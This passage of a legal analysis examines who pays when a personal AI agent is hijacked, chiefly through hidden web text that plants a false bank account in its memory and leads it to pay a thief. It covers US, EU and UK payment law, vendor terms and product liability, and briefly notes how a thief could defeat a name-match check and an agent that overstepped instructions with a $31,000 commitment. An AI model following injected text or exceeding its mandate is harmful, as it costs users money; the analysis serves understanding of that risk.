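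The user in the rent example clearly received no benefit, because the landlord has not received the money. The other two conditions are harder to apply. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so someone else must have initiated the transfer, possibly the user, the vendor or the thief.

A court might treat the agent as the user's tool, as UETA does. In that case the user initiated the transfer, no other person was involved, and the bank owes nothing. The result is the same as if the user had believed a forged email from the landlord and typed in the thief's account number.

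The vendor is a company, so it is a person under the regulation. If its servers sent the payment order with a login the user had supplied, the exception for furnished access devices seems to apply. The user authorised payments to the landlord and the vendor's agent paid a thief, so a court could treat this as exceeded authority under comment 2(m)-2. The user would then bear the full $2,400, plus any later payments the agent made before the user told the bank to stop accepting them.

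Goodwin regards the dispute between user and bank as "largely settled" in this way, whether the user gave the login to a human or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the same exception a "trap" for consumers, but considers it unclear whether the exception covers AI agents, and asks specifically what happens when an agent is compromised. Banks would save money if the exception applied, so their own trade group's doubt carries some weight.

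The user's best argument is that the thief initiated the transfer and used the agent as an instrument. A thief who obtains access by fraud has not received it from the consumer in the sense the exception requires. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a fraudster's transfers as unauthorised even if the fraudster got the account details by hacking a merchant with whom the consumer had willingly shared them. In another example, a fraudster hacks into the consumer's phone and sends money with its mobile wallet. This is closer to a compromised agent, because the fraudster uses the consumer's own payment tool without having to steal the login.

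The bank can reasonably reply that in the CFPB's examples the fraudster obtains the account details or gets into the device, while the thief in the rent example did neither. The thief changed one entry in the agent's memory. Three weeks later the agent made a payment that the user had ordered, on the right day and for the right amount, but to the wrong account. That resembles invoice fraud, in which someone pays a real debt into a fraudster's account. The user's argument would be stronger if the hidden text had made the agent send money immediately, as in the theft from the Grok-linked wallet, because then only the thief would have wanted a payment. The CFPB wrote these examples in 2021 as an aid to compliance, and none of them involves an AI agent.

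Regulation E treats users whose agents are deceived the same as users who fall for a scam themselves, though the former may feel they deserve better treatment because nobody deceived them. If the agent is a tool, its error is the user's own, and if it acts for the vendor, the user gave the vendor access. The user would also bear the loss if a human assistant with their bank login acted on a forged letter from the landlord.

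The deception might help the bank. In agency law, an agent's actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, so a bank could argue that a convincingly deceived agent was authorised to pay. The deception helps the user only if a court accepts that it gave the thief access to the account.

### How much of the $2,400 comes back

The table applies each interpretation to the single rent payment, assuming the user reports it within 60 days of the bank statement that shows it.

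| Who initiated the transfer | Rule that decides the result | User bears | Bank refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, with the agent as a tool | The transfer was authorised | $2,400 | $0 |
| The vendor, with a login from the user | Exception for furnished access devices | $2,400 | $0 |
| The thief, after stealing an access device | Limits for lost or stolen devices | $50 | $2,350 |
| The thief, without the loss or theft of a device | 60-day reporting rule alone | $0 | $2,400 |

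The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the US government's online edition of the rule, applies its $50 and $500 limits only when an access device is lost or stolen. A consumer who notifies the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft bears at most $50. One who waits longer can bear up to $500, but everything above the first $50 must come from transfers made after those two days that the bank proves earlier notice would have prevented.

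If there is only one payment, a delay in reporting it does not increase the user's liability. The $2,400 left the account before the user knew of any problem, so the user bears $50 even after waiting two weeks to call the bank. If the user instead learns of the theft, says nothing, and lets the agent send the next month's rent to the same account, the user bears $500 of the $4,800, provided the bank can show that a prompt call would have stopped the second payment.

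*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that these two limits do not apply if nobody lost or stole an access device. The consumer is then not liable for unauthorised transfers made up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows the first one. The consumer's liability is unlimited for transfers made after those 60 days and before the consumer reports the problem, although the bank must again prove that earlier notice would have prevented them. A landlord will normally complain about missing rent long before the deadline, but the deadline is more dangerous if a planted memory makes the agent pay $15 a month for a subscription that the user never notices.

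Applying only the 60-day rule fits memory poisoning quite well, because the login is still where the user stored it. But the user has to make this argument carefully, because the less access the thief had to the account, the harder it is to claim that the thief initiated the transfer.

The procedure favours the user somewhat more than the definitions do. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the bank must prove that the transfer was authorised. The bank must also investigate promptly and reasonably. In a 2019 case, the CFPB found that an institution had failed to do so when it rejected disputes simply because the consumers had dealt with the same merchants before. A bank should therefore not reject the rent claim merely because the user had not complained about the agent's earlier payments.

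Neither the user's carelessness, such as turning off the agent's confirmation setting, nor a clause in the bank's contract can raise the limits on the user's liability. These protections matter only if the transfer counts as unauthorised, so they do not resolve the dispute over who initiated it.

The vendor may sometimes have the same duties as the bank. Regulation E's definition of a financial institution includes a company that issues an access device and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. This probably excludes a vendor whose agent only logs in to the user's banking website, but it might include one that supplies its own payment wallet. In that case, the user could ask the vendor to investigate and refund the payment, and the liability cap in the vendor's terms could not remove that right. The vendor could still argue that the user had authorised the transfer.

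### Credit cards, network rules and cryptocurrency

A different rule, Regulation Z, limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50 and requires the card issuer to prove that the use was authorised. The limit does not apply if the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin reads this as arguably broad enough to cover an agent that goes beyond its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the question open for credit cards too.

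Apparent authority normally protects someone who was reasonably misled by the cardholder's conduct. An honest shop can claim that protection when an agent with the user's stored card orders an air purifier. A thief who sets up a fake shop and plants a memory sending the agent there cannot, because the thief knows the agent was tricked. But the card issuer may be as innocent as the honest shop, and could argue that the payment looked genuine because the user had given the agent a card. Courts would have to decide whether the issuer's belief or the thief's knowledge counts.

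Credit cards give the user a second way to recover the money. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, did not match the agreement or were not accepted, without proving that the agent lacked authority. If a fake shop sends nothing, non-delivery is much easier to claim than lack of authority. Goodwin points out that merchants usually bear the cost of successful disputes, and worries that users who simply dislike what an agent bought will claim a delivery problem. Regulation E gives the user who paid $2,400 from a bank account no equivalent right to dispute the quality of the purchase.

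Card networks promise more than the law requires. According to Benton, Visa, Mastercard and Discover generally provide that a consumer bears nothing for unauthorised debit card payments, subject to exclusions. If the bank's agreement with the customer includes that promise, the bank must keep it even where Regulation E would have let it charge the customer $50. But the promise covers only unauthorised payments, for which the law already makes the bank bear all but that $50. If the agent's payment counts as authorised, the user still bears the full amount.

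In 2026 Visa and Mastercard issued rules or guidance for payments by agents. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user authorised, and keep records of each transaction. A provider that follows the rules will probably avoid network fines, but its users can still sue it. The rules could help those users, because a provider that ignored a required limit would find it harder to argue that its agent stayed within its authority.

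Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, takes a similar approach with digitally signed records of what the user asked for and approved. The effect on a claim depends on whether the false information enters before or after the user signs. If the user signs an instruction to pay the landlord's old account and the agent pays a new one, the record shows that the agent departed from the instruction. If the agent fills in the false account number from its memory and the user signs without noticing, the record becomes the bank's best evidence that the user approved the payment.

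Cryptocurrency offers the least protection. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is uncertain whether Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency payments, and warns that new payment systems such as x402, which lets software pay with digital currency, may lack the card networks' protections. The association represents banks that compete with these systems, but nobody can normally reverse a completed transfer on a public blockchain. An agent told to find the cheapest way to pay could choose such a system to save a few dollars in card fees, and the user might lose any right to a refund without having chosen the payment method.

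### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the payer. It may charge the payer at most €50 when someone has used a lost, stolen or misappropriated means of payment. The payer loses this protection if they act fraudulently, or if they deliberately or through gross negligence (serious carelessness) fail in their duty to keep login details safe.

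The directive gives the user a better argument than Regulation E does. It has no equivalent of comment 2(m)-2, which makes a consumer who gives someone access bear the whole loss when that person exceeds their authority. A European bank could still argue that the user consented through the agent. If it loses that argument, it has to show that giving the agent access was grossly negligent, which will be difficult if the vendor is a well-known company that advertises payments as a feature. A vendor that starts payments from users' bank accounts as a service generally needs a licence, and it must compensate the bank if it is responsible for an unauthorised payment.

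European security rules also make it harder for an agent to send money without the user. Before most online transfers to a new account, the bank must ask for two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and show the payer the amount and the recipient. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. If the planted memory pairs the landlord's name with a thief's account number, this check should catch the mismatch. The thief could avoid the warning by also planting a false claim that the landlord has hired a rent collection company whose name matches the account.

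These safeguards can leave the user without a refund. If the user approves the transfer on a phone without noticing that the account is new, the payment is authorised, and the directive generally gives no refund to users who were tricked into approving a payment. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which will require banks to refund consumers when fraudsters impersonate the consumer's own bank. That rule does not cover a thief who impersonates a landlord. The regulation also has a long transition period, so the 2015 directive still governs payments made in December 2026.

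The UK's rules on unauthorised payments resemble the EU's, and consumers can be charged at most £35. Since October 7, 2024, a separate scheme has gone further, requiring banks to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money themselves. It covers bank transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The customer's bank must normally pay within five business days, and it recovers half the cost from the bank that received the money. It may deduct up to £100, and may refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Customers have 13 months to claim.

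The scheme applies when a fraudster deceives a consumer into transferring money to someone the consumer did not intend to pay. A bank might object that the fraudster deceived the agent and not the consumer. But if the agent's payment counts as the consumer's own, the deception still caused the consumer to pay the wrong person, which is the harm the scheme exists to cover. If the payment does not count as the consumer's own, it looks unauthorised, and the bank must refund it under the older rules.

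A court could still find that neither rule covers the user, for example by holding that the user consented through the agent but that the scheme protects only humans who were themselves deceived. Without such a ruling, a British tenant who lost £1,800 this way would have a good claim to at least £1,700 from the bank. An American bank can also argue that the payment was the customer's own, but without this risk, because Regulation E does not require banks to reimburse customers for payments they were tricked into making.

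## What vendors' terms of service exclude, and when courts set them aside

An American user whose bank refuses a refund can still bring a claim under their contract with the vendor. But the vendor wrote the contract, and most clauses that matter after an attack favour the vendor.

### Who answers for the agent's actions

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect for American consumers since January 1, 2026, provide the service "as is", meaning without any promise about its quality. They specifically do not promise that content will be "secure or not lost or altered", which matters if a user loses a photo archive. Users must also check the AI's output before using it, with human review "as appropriate". That duty suits a chatbot whose answers a person reads, but a user cannot review a rent payment in advance if the agent makes it without asking.

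Anthropic's and Microsoft's terms explicitly cover actions. Under the American version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, users are responsible for "all Actions" and should not rely on them without independent confirmation. Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025), effective October 24, 2025, make users "solely responsible" for the actions they request and the consequences. The terms also describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", although Microsoft has since confirmed that this wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*. Users who dispute a payment for something they bought through Copilot must take it up with their bank, card issuer or wallet provider.

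The user could argue that the payment to the thief was not an "action" as the terms define it. Microsoft defines actions as tasks that Copilot performs "on your behalf at your request", and Anthropic ties them to the user's inputs. The user in the rent example asked for a payment to the landlord, and the thief's account number came from a stranger's web page. The vendor would reply that the user requested both the summary and the payment. American courts generally read unclear terms against the company that drafted them, so the user might win this point.

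Anthropic and Microsoft also require consumers to indemnify them, or cover the company's losses from certain claims. If the leaked tax file contains a spouse's records and the spouse sues the vendor, the vendor could try to recover its losses from the user whose agent the attacker tricked. OpenAI asks only businesses for an indemnity.

### What the caps leave

Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents should owe their users, compared the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in April 2026. It found that all four shift risk to the user and that paying for a subscription makes little difference. The table adds Microsoft and OpenClaw, whose developers distribute it under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence. The table assumes a paying user has spent $20 a month for a year.

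| Supplier | Terms effective | Liability cap | Paying user | Free user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 1, 2026 | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | $100 |
| Anthropic | October 8, 2025 | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | $100 |
| Google | May 22, 2024 | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $240 | $200 |
| xAI | April 10, 2026 | Fees paid or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | $100 |
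| Microsoft | September 30, 2025 | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | $20 | $10 |
| OpenClaw | Undated licence | No liability | $0 | $0 |

Microsoft revised its services agreement on September 30, 2026, but the summary of changes from Microsoft (2026) lists none to the cap.

If the caps hold, a paying user who lost $2,400 recovers at most $240 and bears the other $2,160. With Microsoft, the user bears $2,380. The caps depend on what the user paid for the service, not on how much money the agent can access. Someone who has paid OpenAI $200 a month for a year has a cap of $2,400, enough to cover the full loss.

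Even that user might recover nothing, because OpenAI also excludes "indirect" and "consequential" losses. In American contract law, direct loss is roughly the value of the promised service the customer did not get. Consequential loss is further harm that results from the failure. A vendor would call the stolen rent consequential. The user could answer that paying the right person is what a payment agent is for, so a misdirected payment is the direct result of its failure. Anthropic avoids this dispute by excluding direct losses as well, so its cap matters only if a court rejects that exclusion.

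The terms set the same caps when the user is physically injured. If a wrong dose causes $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages, OpenAI's liability cap for a $20-a-month subscriber is still $240. OpenAI also tells users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice, and xAI prohibits "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect safety or well-being, so a vendor could also argue that the user broke its terms. But courts are much less willing to enforce a cap against an injured person than against someone who has only lost money.

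### When American courts refuse to enforce the terms

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law in their terms. Under the state's doctrine of unconscionability, a court can strike out a term that is unfair both in how the parties agreed to it (procedural unconscionability) and in what it provides (substantive unconscionability). A court needs less of one kind when there is more of the other. There is already some procedural unfairness because consumers cannot negotiate these terms. Exclusions that took consumers by surprise would add to it, but Anthropic prints its exclusions in capitals, which it says is "to make sure that you see it".

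It is harder for the user to show that the cap itself is too one-sided. The vendor would argue that it cannot sell a $20 service while insuring every account the agent can reach. The user would point out that the vendor advertises payments as a feature, controls the agent's memory and offers no option to buy a higher cap. California courts routinely enforce caps between businesses, but either side could win a consumer case about stolen rent money.

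An injured user has better precedents. In *Lhotka v. Geographic Expeditions* (2010), a hiker died on Kilimanjaro on a trip with a tour company that had limited its liability to the price of the trip and required arbitration in San Francisco. A California appeals court found the arbitration agreement unconscionable, partly because of that limit. The state's commercial code also presumes that limiting damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, although an online agent may not count as goods.

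Courts can also reject a term on public policy grounds. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form that patients had to sign releasing a hospital from liability for negligence. The court considered whether the public needs the service, whether the customer has any bargaining power and whether they can pay extra for protection. An agent that manages medicines fits these criteria better than one that buys air purifiers.

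California's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In April 2025 the state's supreme court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* that this rule applies to caps on damages for wilful injury as well as to complete exemptions. Companies can still limit their liability for an ordinary breach of contract. A vendor whose agent follows instructions hidden in text has not usually injured the user on purpose, so the rule would rarely help the user recover their losses.

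A claim of gross negligence is more likely to succeed. California courts define gross negligence as a failure to take even slight care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. They generally refuse to enforce advance releases from liability for it, and they would probably treat a $100 cap the same way, since a cap that low is close to a full release.

*Delta Air Lines v. CrowdStrike* tests, on a much larger scale, whether a claim of gross negligence can overcome a contract's limit on damages. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled some 7,000 flights, put its losses at more than $500 million and sued in a Georgia state court. CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited damages to single-digit millions. Georgia courts, like California's, generally don't let a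 contract excuse gross negligence.

In May 2025 the judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, along with part of its fraud claim. The judge pointed to Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. At that stage the court had to assume Delta's allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or whether the cap would stand.

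A user whose rent went to a thief would have a harder time than Delta showing gross negligence. CrowdStrike's own code crashed the computers with no attacker involved, whereas an agent vendor could blame the thief and produce its security tests. OpenAI, which tested its always-on agents against thousands of malicious emails, would have a strong defense. A vendor that let its agent store strangers' text and make payments without ever testing for injection would be more like CrowdStrike as Delta describes it.

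### Terms for business customers

Large customers like Delta can negotiate their terms, and even standard business terms can be more generous than consumer ones. One version of OpenAI's business terms limits each side's liability to 12 months' fees but lifts the limit for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI also indemnifies enterprise customers against claims that the AI's output infringes intellectual property, but that indemnity would not cover stolen rent, a deleted archive or a wrong dose.

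Some vendors' terms also require customers to indemnify the vendor. Secure Agentics, a security newsletter, notes that Anthropic's commercial customers must judge for themselves whether output is fit for use and must indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from their use of it. The newsletter describes a chief executive who wrongly assumed that the model provider would be responsible if the model went rogue. A small company that builds a personal agent on another company's model could face claims from its own users, have little recourse against the model developer, and have to cover the developer's costs if users sue the developer too.

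Business terms also tend to deny explicitly that the AI company is the customer's agent. Loyal Agents found such clauses in the business terms of OpenAI and xAI but in none of the four sets of consumer terms. A consumer could therefore argue that the vendor owes the same legal duties of loyalty and care as a human agent. This argument is untested, and the vendors never accept such duties in their terms. Loyal Agents proposes that they should, and adds that a company building on another developer's model can promise its customers more than that developer does.

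### What arbitration does to a $2,400 claim

After up to 60 days of informal negotiation, OpenAI requires most consumer disputes to go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker resolves them instead of a court. Users also give up the right to join a class action. They can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, but someone who learns about a planted memory months later has missed that deadline. Microsoft also requires arbitration and a class-action waiver in the United States.

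In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax, the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides a California rule against many class waivers, which stop customers from bringing claims as a group. Critics say these waivers keep people from pursuing small claims, because few lawyers will take one unless they can combine it with others. A 2015 study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supports the critics. In six consumer finance markets, it found only about 25 arbitration cases a year in which consumers claimed $1,000 or less. By contrast, class settlements in consumer finance made about 32 million people a year eligible for relief.

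Then lawyers began filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once. Companies had usually promised to pay most of the arbitration fees, which alone could exceed the cost of a settlement. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in filing fees. Amazon faced more than 75,000 demands from users of its Echo voice assistant and dropped its arbitration clause in 2021.

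OpenAI's current terms reduce that pressure. When 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. If one web page tricked 1,000 agents and all their users filed such claims, OpenAI would face 20 sets of fees instead of 1,000. In September 2026, Microsoft added a requirement that the parties try to settle the remaining cases through mediation after each batch of related cases, with Microsoft paying the mediator. Courts don't always enforce such terms. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a ticket seller's arbitration terms, partly because the results of a few test cases could bind other customers who had no part in them.

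The cap may discourage lawyers more than arbitration does. If each of those 1,000 users lost $2,400, their losses total $2.4 million, but with a cap of $240 each they could recover only $240,000. A lawyer who takes a third would earn $80 per client. Mass arbitration is a workable strategy for capped claims only if the fees pressure the company into settling, or if the lawyers can get the cap set aside.

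A user with one claim for $2,400 could more simply sue in small claims court, where filing is cheap and people usually appear without a lawyer. OpenAI's terms exempt individual small claims cases from arbitration, and California's limit for individuals is $12,500. The user would still have to persuade the judge to set aside the liability cap, and would have to explain memory poisoning without an expert.

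Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause or class waiver, so users could bring a class action. But they must sue in San Francisco, and they waive claims under the laws of other jurisdictions. For a user in Ohio, the trip to San Francisco could cost more than the $120 liability cap.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European consumers have stronger protection. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including limits on liability for death or injury, inappropriate limits on the consumer's rights when a company performs badly, and some compulsory arbitration clauses. A vendor cannot avoid these rules for its EU customers simply by choosing California law.

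National courts must consider whether a term is unfair even if the consumer does not ask them to, which helps people without lawyers. They also cannot raise an unfair cap to a reasonable amount. If a court finds a €100 cap unfair, it removes the cap and applies ordinary national law, so a vendor that sets a very low cap risks having no cap. The user must still prove a claim under that law. A separate rule prevents companies from excluding EU product liability by contract.

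The UK version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) does not require users to indemnify the company, and it does not limit Anthropic's liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 would make such a limit ineffective anyway, so an injured user who proves negligence can claim in full.

Liability for stolen rent is less clear. Anthropic accepts responsibility in these terms for foreseeable loss caused by its breach or negligence, and its own warnings about prompt injection make a theft easy to foresee. A later clause limits its total liability to the greater of six months' fees and £100, "except as otherwise set out in this Section 10". But the liability clauses are in section 11, and section 10 is about who owns the service. A user could argue that the promise to cover foreseeable loss is one of the exceptions to the cap. The 2015 Act requires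 courts to read an ambiguous term in the way that most favours the consumer.

A British court could also find the cap unfair, and how easily depends partly on what the vendor supplies. If a paid agent counts as digital content, the vendor cannot restrict liability for failing to meet the Act's standards of quality and fitness for purpose. If it is a service, the vendor may cap its liability for careless work, provided the cap is fair and the consumer can recover at least the price paid. The Act also gives consumers a remedy when a vendor's lack of reasonable care allows its digital content to damage their other digital content, which could include the photo archive.

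Under British law, an arbitration clause in a consumer contract is also automatically unfair for claims of £5,000 or less. A tenant who lost £1,800 can therefore go to court even if the vendor's terms require arbitration.

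## Product liability in the United States

An American user can try to avoid the vendor's terms by claiming that the agent was a defective product. This is a tort claim, so the user can bring it against a separate model developer as well as the vendor. Courts generally don't let a seller's terms limit liability when a defective new product injures a consumer, so a $240 cap would probably not hold against the user who received the wrong dose.

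The user has to show that the agent is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a kind of loss that tort law compensates. The first requirement is harder to meet for the wrong dose than for the stolen rent, because advice looks less like the working of a product than a payment does. The third is harder to meet for the stolen rent, because courts compensate bodily injury far more readily than stolen money.

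### Whether an agent is a product

Product liability is mostly state law, and the states built it around physical goods. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of American law, defines a product as tangible personal property that someone distributes commercially. It allows courts to include other things distributed and used in a similar way, but for years most courts left software out. In *From Code to Courtroom*, Berbari and Laws cite a Kentucky federal court that refused to treat the ideas in video games as products, and a New York one that classed Amazon's website as a service. Statutes in Tennessee and Ohio still limit products to tangible things, so a user there may have to bring another kind of claim.

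The best-known ruling in the other direction is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after becoming attached to a character in the Character.AI chatbot app, and his mother sued the app's maker and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let product claims proceed over the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over what the characters said.

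The judge also let the mother pursue Google as a component maker. According to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), a component maker can be liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and thereby made the product defective. A model developer that only sells access to its model could deny that either condition applies. A developer that helped the vendor design the agent's memory would be more exposed to liability.

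The parties in *Garcia* settled on January 7, 2026, and most of the terms are undisclosed. The judge had earlier refused to send the ruling to an appeals court, so no higher court has reviewed it. Other judges may follow the ruling but don't have to. It decided only that the mother's allegations, if true, could support a claim.

Other trial courts have reached similar results. In *Doe v. Lyft* (2024), a federal court in Kansas allowed a product claim over a ride-hailing app that had approved a driver whose photo did not match his licence. A federal court in California examined social media platforms feature by feature and found that several features could count as products. But Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a California state court rejected product claims against social media companies because each user experiences a platform differently.

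OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three Florida lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Florida's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI on grounds that include strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against the company in one week of October 2026.

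Critics think *Garcia* was wrong from the start. Eric Goldman argues in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that intangible things are never products. Goldman also calls the line between an app's design and its expression illusory, because nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. That objection is strong against a chatbot whose only output is conversation, but much weaker in the rent example, where the alleged defects are a missing source label and a missing question before payment, and the output is a bank transfer.

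The wrong dose is harder to classify as a product defect if the agent only tells the user a number. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The court distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products. The user would therefore have a stronger case against the way the agent stores medical facts than against the sentence it produced. The comparison with a book would be much weaker if the agent controlled an automatic pill dispenser.

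Sharkey would ask whether a company mass-produces the software and can cause widespread harm with it, rather than whether the software is tangible. Under that test, off-the-shelf software is a product and custom-made software is closer to a service. The user's complaint concerns the code that decides what enters a personal agent's memory. That code is the same for every customer, although a vendor could argue that each agent becomes unique as it learns about its user.

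### Whether the design is defective

Product law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as when a hairline crack makes a bottle explode. A compromised agent runs as its vendor designed it, so the user has to show a defect in the design or the warnings.

Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page does not expect the page to change the landlord's bank details in the agent's memory, so an agent that stores beliefs from web pages without marking their source does badly on this test. An agent that pays a new account without asking is a closer case. Many users would expect it to ask first, but this user told the agent to pay the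 rent every month and may have chosen a setting that skips confirmations.

The user may not be able to rely on the consumer expectations test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to cases in which everyday experience tells jurors how safely a product should perform. A vendor would argue that jurors have no everyday experience of how software ranks and stores memories.

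Most courts apply some form of the risk-utility test to design, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The 1998 Restatement also requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, but Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this especially demanding version. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the user shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

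For the agent's memory, the obvious alternative design is to label entries by source and restrict those from strangers. The vendor would point out that the strict version Das and colleagues tested made the agent much less useful. The user could propose a narrower design, such as labelling every entry but restricting only bank details, addresses and medical doses. The user would need an expert to show that this design works, and hiring one could cost more than the stolen rent.

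The user's stronger argument is that the agent should have asked for confirmation before paying. The alternative design is simple, and it would cause little inconvenience because most people rarely pay new accounts. Asking for confirmation would also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) recounts how a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos and woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard under which developers would build agents to check the limits of their instructions and keep records that investigators can use. A court that adopted this standard would probably regard an unconfirmed payment to a stranger's account as a design failure.

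### Warnings and weaknesses that nobody can fully fix

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable danger that is not obvious. Vendors publish warnings about prompt injection, and some warn specifically about theft. But a general warning that web pages may contain malicious instructions does not inform the user that a page the agent reads today could cause it to send the rent to the wrong account three weeks later. A useful warning about memory would state that the agent may save information supplied by strangers. A useful warning about payments would appear beside the setting that turns off confirmation.

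The user must also show that a better warning would have prevented the loss. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The user in the rent example could say that a clear warning would have persuaded them to leave confirmation on, and the vendor could question whether the user had read any of its other warnings. The duty to warn can continue after the sale if the seller learns of a substantial risk. This matters more for an agent than for a household appliance, because the vendor can reach every user through the agent.

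Vendors may argue that the law can demand only a warning, because nobody knows how to stop prompt injection completely. An older Restatement, from 1965, supports a version of this argument. It says that some products, such as the rabies vaccine, are unavoidably unsafe but so useful that selling them with a proper warning is reasonable. Most courts have applied the rule only to drugs and medical devices.

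The comparison with a vaccine also fails for most of what went wrong in the rent example. A vaccine's maker cannot remove the side effects without losing the protection. An agent's vendor cannot guarantee that the model will ignore a stranger's text, but it decides whether the agent can save an account number from that text and pay it without asking the user. Under the 1998 Restatement, a warning is not a substitute for a reasonable design that would remove the danger. The vendor has a better argument when the user wants an agent that reads and answers email all day without supervision. Any safeguard strong enough to prevent every leak would stop the agent from doing that job, so a court might accept a clear warning about the remaining risk.

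### Whether tort law pays for the loss

The economic loss rule generally prevents users of a defective product from recovering purely economic losses through product liability. Damage to the product itself counts as economic loss. The US Supreme Court applied the rule to maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which defective ship turbines had damaged only themselves.

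The Court expected buyers to protect themselves by contract, but consumers who buy personal agents cannot negotiate the vendor's terms. Courts usually apply the rule to consumers anyway, so a strict liability claim for the $2,400 would probably fail even if the agent was a defective product. The user could argue that the thief took their property, but a court is likely to see a misdirected payment as a financial loss, because a bank balance is legally a debt that the bank owes its customer.

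The rule does not block the injured user's claim, and people have begun suing over AI health advice. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that dangerous advice from ChatGPT delayed treatment until a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). That case involves no attacker, but the kind of loss is the same.

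States make exceptions to the economic loss rule, most often for fraud, a special relationship between the parties, or a duty independent of their contract. In data-breach cases, the result can depend heavily on which state's law applies. After thieves stole card data from the retailer TJX, banks sued over their fraud losses. They argued that the card data was their property and that the breach had made it worthless. In 2009 a federal appeals court applying Massachusetts law rejected their negligence claims because it found no physical destruction of property. In 2013 another appeals court, applying New Jersey law, let banks sue the payment processor Heartland for negligence over a similar breach, partly because Heartland could foresee exactly which companies would suffer losses.

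*Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) is more useful to consumers. Hackers stole the records of about 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania medical centre, and criminals used them to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the employer had a duty to protect the data it collected, and that the economic loss rule did not bar the employees' claims because the duty did not come from a contract. A user whose agent leaked a tax file could argue that the vendor owes the same duty, and the rent victim could extend the argument to stored bank access. But *Dittman* was a negligence case, so both would have to prove that the vendor was careless.

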